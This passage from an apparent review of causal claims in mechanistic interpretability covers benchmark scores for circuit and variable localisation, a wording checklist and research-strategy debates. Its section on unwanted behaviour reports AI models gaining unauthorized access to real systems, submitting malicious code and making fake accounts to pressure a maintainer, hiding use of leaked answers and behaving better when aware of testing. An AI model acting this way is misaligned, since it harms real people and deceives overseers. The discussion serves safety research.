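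The figure of one half is rough, because language models did the labelling and people checked only part of it. The figure also depends on how we read verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues count as a strong causal claim but some researchers use to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe the gaps as potential ones.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, compare mechanistic interpretability with economics, where a paper on a causal effect normally states early on which assumptions identify the effect. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five presented a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for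 the claim to hold. Lin and Liu also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

The table gives some examples of wording, with a regression for comparison.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from layer 12 | "Layer 12 contains information about whether the model will refuse" | "Layer 12 decides whether to refuse" |
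| Patching three heads changes the refusal rate | "Changing these heads changes how often the model refuses these prompts" | "These heads are the refusal mechanism" |
| Adding a direction makes replies more polite | "This direction can be used to make replies more polite" | "This is the model's politeness variable" |
| An algorithm predicts 95% of swaps, using rotations | "With rotations, the algorithm predicts 95% of swaps on inputs like these" | "The network runs this algorithm" |
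| Regressing Y on X and Z gives X a coefficient of 2 | "Among cases with the same Z, the fitted Y rises by 2 per unit of X" | "Raising X by one unit raises Y by 2" |

The stronger statements may be true. The one about regression follows if Z satisfies the back-door criterion and the equation has the right form, and the others likewise need further evidence or assumptions. Before making one of them, a researcher can go through this checklist:

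1. State whether the claim is about causes in the model or in the world, and define the exact quantity and the range of inputs.
2. Describe the intervention, including the replacement values, and the class of maps allowed.
3. Search deliberately for a rival explanation. If one fits equally well, find an intervention on which the two disagree, or report both.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on networks with random weights and report the difference in scores.
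5. Test the explanation on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find it, such as new names or new sentence patterns.
6. Overwrite the parts that the explanation leaves out, and check whether the patched activations stay within their normal range.
7. Give an interval that covers different prompts and random seeds.
8. Name the assumption most likely to be false, and say how the conclusion would change without it.

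## How well the methods do on benchmarks and on large language models

To find out which methods tend to produce good explanations, researchers have to run them on the same networks and tasks and score them the same way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) for this purpose, and it covers small and medium-sized open models. Most of the evidence about internal causes in the largest commercial models comes from the companies that built them.

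### Scoring circuits

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small and three newer models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the indirect-object task, it includes two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. All methods use the same pairs of inputs for patching, and the final test uses data that competitors never see. For the indirect-object task, these data contain new names, which guards against explanations that work only for familiar names.

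The faithfulness of a circuit is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" means the network with every part ablated. Larger circuits usually have a higher f, so the benchmark scores circuits of several sizes from each method, starting at 0.1% of the network's connections, and plots f against size. The *performance ratio* is the area under this curve, and the *model distance* is the area between the curve and the line f = 1.

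Suppose one method's circuits have the same logit difference as the model at every size. Its performance ratio is 1 and its model distance is 0. Another method's circuits have twice the model's logit difference at every size up to half the connections, and the same logit difference beyond that. Its ratio is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and its distance is 0.5. The second method is better at finding parts that help with the task, while the first is better at describing what the model does, including parts that lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2. Earlier papers often called both goals "faithfulness".

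The table gives the model distance for some of the methods, so lower is better. Gaps mark combinations that were too expensive to run.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Llama, indirect object | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
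| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Averaged gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask over all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Similarity between parts, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall, although it only estimates the effects that exact patching measures. Exact patching was slightly better on GPT-2 but far worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. But the learned mask, which considers many edges together, did no better than averaged gradients.

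Circuits made of whole heads and blocks did worse, probably because including a head or block counts as including all its outgoing edges. The method in the last row draws an edge wherever one part's output closely resembles the next part's input, without using interventions. It did worse than random circuits in three of the benchmark's eleven combinations of model and task.

The very low scores are less impressive than they look, because people usually want small circuits, and the smallest ones hardly affect the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with less than 1% of the edges and everything with more would still have a distance of 0.01. The test also favours methods that resemble it. Because it patches from another input, the researchers expected circuits found the same way to beat those found by mean ablation, and they did.

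The researchers also trained a small model to carry out a given circuit for the indirect-object task, so that they could check the methods against a known answer. They measured how well each method ranked the real edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance. A second version of averaged gradients scored highest, at 0.81, while the version that did best on the ordinary models scored 0.71. Attribution patching with mean ablation scored 0.78, although it was one of the weaker edge methods on the ordinary models. Exact patching scored only 0.28. This is just one small network, but it suggests that a method can be good at reproducing a model's behaviour without being the best at finding the connections responsible.

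*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a second round, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a method that learns which edges to prune. On the indirect-object task, this raised the best performance ratio from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen.

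Another team resampled the examples and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples, much as an analyst might drop a coefficient whose confidence interval includes zero. They also used a better way of choosing among the remaining edges. With both changes, the model distance was 0.08 or less in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, Llama on multiple-choice questions, it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A third team's method, which scores whole paths, had a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task but 0.57 for Qwen on the same task, which is not far from random. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times.

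### Scoring variables

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable. The researchers wrote an algorithm for each task. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is third in the base question and first in the source question. If we swap in the source's position variable, the model should answer with the letter of the base question's first option. If we swap in the source's letter variable, the model should answer with that letter, wherever it appears in the base question. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps whose results the algorithm predicts correctly.

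Distributed alignment search learns new directions for each variable. The alternatives take a fixed set of units and learn which to swap. These units can be sparse autoencoder features or "neurons", here meaning the individual numbers in an activation list. The table gives results for Llama as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Alignment search | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole list |
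|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, easy science | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Whether to carry a one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Alignment search did best across the tasks, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable being located. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is more informative because the same procedure chose which units to swap for both. On average across layers, autoencoder features never did better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons for locating a known variable, and note that autoencoders also did poorly compared with simple ways of steering a model in another benchmark.

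Sparse autoencoders could still be useful despite this result, because they are also used to propose variables that nobody has thought of, and the benchmark tests only variables specified in advance. The result also doesn't show that single neurons are the right units, because alignment search, using directions that mix many neurons, did better than single neurons on most variables.

Some of the scores are low. In the test on cities, swapping the whole list gets about half of the cases right, because half of the swaps should change the answer and half should not. Alignment search's average of 58% for countries is a modest improvement on that. For the carry variable, Gemma 2's scores were at chance and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. The models may not have such a variable, or they may store it in a form that no single set of directions captures. Mueller and colleagues wrote that beating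 these scores would take genuine progress. That now looks too optimistic, because *Parasite Features* showed that a slightly more flexible map can produce a convincing carry variable in Llama that the model hardly needs for addition.

For the indirect-object task, the benchmark's algorithm is a linear model that predicts GPT-2's logit difference from two yes-or-no variables. One records whether the S-inhibition heads carry the right signal about the repeated name's identity, and the other records the same for its position. Swapping directions within the heads gave lower mean squared errors (2.08 for identity and 2.20 for position) than swapping whole heads (2.82 and 2.45). A linear model can thus be a useful hypothesis about part of a non-linear network, and an intervention can test it.

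In the second round, one team added a non-linear function to alignment search during training. For Llama, the average score rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country, and from 63% to 72% for its language. A version with an extra layer did about as well. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps can find variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for further controls. The version without the extra layer did not improve the carry score, which is some evidence that it doesn't find every variable researchers look for. Running it on networks with random weights would be a stronger test.

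### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

A located variable is more useful if we can use it to predict what the model will do on inputs unlike those used to find it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this by predicting whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

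They proposed two methods. *Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the model is using the algorithm's key variables on the given inputs. *Value probing* reads the values of those variables from the activations and uses them to predict whether the answer will be right. For instance, in a network that adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b, counterfactual simulation could test whether replacing S with another value still changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, and value probing could use the stored value of S to predict whether the answer will be right.

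Both methods predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they beat methods that ignore the causal role of the internal features they use. Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour are the most robust for predicting correctness.

The earlier network with units h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and output y = 3h₁ suggests why. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are yes-or-no variables that agree in 90% of familiar inputs but only 50% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor that predicts the output from h₂ is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor that uses h₁ is always right, because h₁ produces the output whatever x₂ is. Validation on familiar inputs would show only a 10-point difference in accuracy between the two monitors.

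The advantage can disappear if the network switches to another mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, so it helps to check that the network still uses the variable. Both methods also require someone to find the key variables first, which is feasible for tasks with a known algorithm but much harder for a question such as whether an AI agent will break its instructions.

### Investigating unwanted behaviour

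AI companies now regularly face that harder question. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studies of how models think at other levels of description.

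One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation drove its decision.

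Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The company found them by searching records of what the models had done, and it does not usually find such incidents through interpretability. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, but found no other cases as severe.

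A fifth incident shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a known behaviour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

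Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and the earlier incidents to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are plausible descriptions of what the models did. But to treat motivated reasoning as a cause in the model, researchers would need to find a corresponding internal variable and show that changing it changes the behaviour.

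Anthropic and AISI investigated separately and published their results on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are that training had improved and that the newer models were more aware of being tested.

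Comparing the models' behaviour cannot settle this, because newer models may differ in both respects. Training could also affect behaviour through awareness, which would then be a mediator. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20% of runs and a newer one in 2%. If researchers suppress the newer model's internal signal that it is in a test, and it then misbehaves in 15% of runs, most of the improvement depended on awareness. If the figure stays at 2%, the improvement probably doesn't depend on that signal. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the model outside a test. The experiment would need a signal that carries awareness of testing and little else, or suppressing it might disrupt the task itself.

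Internal evidence is available for an example from an early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, describes a task in which the model ran too broad a database query and accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to use. It submitted the leaked value but deliberately widened its confidence interval to make it "tight but not implausibly tight".

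During this episode, features that Anthropic had labelled as rationalizing theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. The researchers also used an *activation verbalizer*, a language model that translates activations into ordinary text. Its output described the activations as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Anthropic was "fairly confident" that this and a similar case were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than to pursue hidden goals. It did not observe either behaviour in the final version.

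The record of what the model did, including its remark about the interval, is already strong evidence of concealment. The internal evidence agrees but shows only an association. A label such as "avoiding suspicion" may correctly predict which texts activate a feature without showing what the feature does, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic labels scored highly even on random structure. A verbalizer can also produce a fluent description that is wrong. A causal test would be to suppress these features, rerun the task from the same point, and check whether the model still widened the interval or instead disclosed the leak.

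### Solving measurable problems or understanding the whole network

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction a year before Anthropic did. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, a smaller task that can give clear feedback, such as detecting a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

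They also advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. Curiosity can still guide a project, but they suggest limiting the time spent exploring and then checking the result on a proxy task. The benchmark's results support trying simple methods first in one respect. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing to train, and their scores might have looked like a success if they hadn't been compared with plain neurons.

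Some critics think this approach will select the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods which look inside a model need more resources than methods which only use its outputs, but have to beat them on the same measure. The work that survives will then be whatever improves the measure, even if it adds little understanding. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, so asking researchers to justify their work by its expected uses might exclude the most important discoveries. This is a fair reason not to put every researcher on proxy tasks, but it doesn't help us choose which of many unproven projects to support.

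Joshi and colleagues make a more precise objection. They accept measurable goals but argue that success on a proxy task carries over to new situations only under certain conditions, which researchers should state. In one of their examples, sentiment and topic always change together in the texts used to train a feature-finding method. The method may find a feature that predicts sentiment perfectly, but researchers cannot tell from the data whether it represents sentiment, topic or a mixture of the two. If the proxy task contains only complaints about hotels and praise for films, a feature of any of these kinds would score perfectly, and researchers would need other texts, such as praise for a hotel, to tell them apart.

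This is the same problem as collinearity, and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't help. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they can make, and the explanations that those interventions would not distinguish. For some methods, mathematical results show when data with enough independent variation are sufficient to recover the concepts, except for their order and scale. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the data that may not hold in a deployed language model.

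The two positions are more compatible than they appear. Huang and colleagues used a measurable task, predicting errors, and found that causal variables helped most on unfamiliar inputs. A company that only needs to flag a known behaviour in familiar text can reasonably use the probe with the best score. A company that expects its inputs to change, or wants to know what caused an incident, also has to rule out other explanations of the probe's score. Barez and colleagues list how proxies relate to the real goal among the field's open problems.

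In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of early work on circuits in neural networks, defended the more ambitious aim, arguing that most neurons can be understood. Chris Potts, a co-author of the main work on causal abstraction, and Jacob Hilton disagreed. Whether most neurons can be understood depends partly on what counts as understanding. Predicting when a neuron is active is a weaker standard than predicting how the output will change when someone alters the neuron. The results on verb agreement in Llama, where about 200 neurons accounted for most of the behaviour, suggest that neurons can be useful units for some behaviours. In the benchmark, however, learned directions captured several variables better than any selection of neurons did. But many of the benchmark's "neurons" are positions in the residual stream, to which many parts of the network add their results, so the benchmark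 is weaker evidence about the units inside the MLP blocks.
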